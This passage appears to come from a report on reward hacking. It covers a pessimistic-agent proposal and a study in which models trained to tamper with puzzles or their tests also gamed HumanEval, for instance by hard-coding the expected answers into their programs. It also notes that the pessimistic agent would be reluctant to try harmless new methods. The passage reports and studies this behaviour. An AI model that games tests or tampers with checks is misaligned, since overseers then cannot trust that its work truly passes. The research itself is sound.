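In theory, an agent could avoid both kinds of shortcut by being cautious about anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that judges each plan by the most pessimistic of several plausible models of the world and sometimes lets a mentor decide. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given class, even if its designers did not think of that event. If nobody had ever covered the camera or filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the agent would probably do neither. But it would also be reluctant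 to try harmless new methods, and the calculation is intractable in general.

The best practical evidence for a shared remedy is that Khalifa and colleagues' models, which had learned in training to tamper with a puzzle or its test, also cheated on other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, they gamed the visible tests, for example by writing the expected answers into their programs. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards as well as a particular trick.

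The largest penalty for tampering with the puzzles reduced gaming on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, and on another set of programming problems from 14% to 3%. So a remedy aimed at one kind of cheating also reduced the other. However, the figures come from a single model, and another language model judged which programs counted as cheating. Its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial. The 15% rate on HumanEval is also five times the original rate.

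This kind of transfer depends on an agent that applies habits learned in one task to other tasks. The program that played CoastRunners learned only that game, so stopping it from driving in circles would not have made it less likely to tamper with a score.
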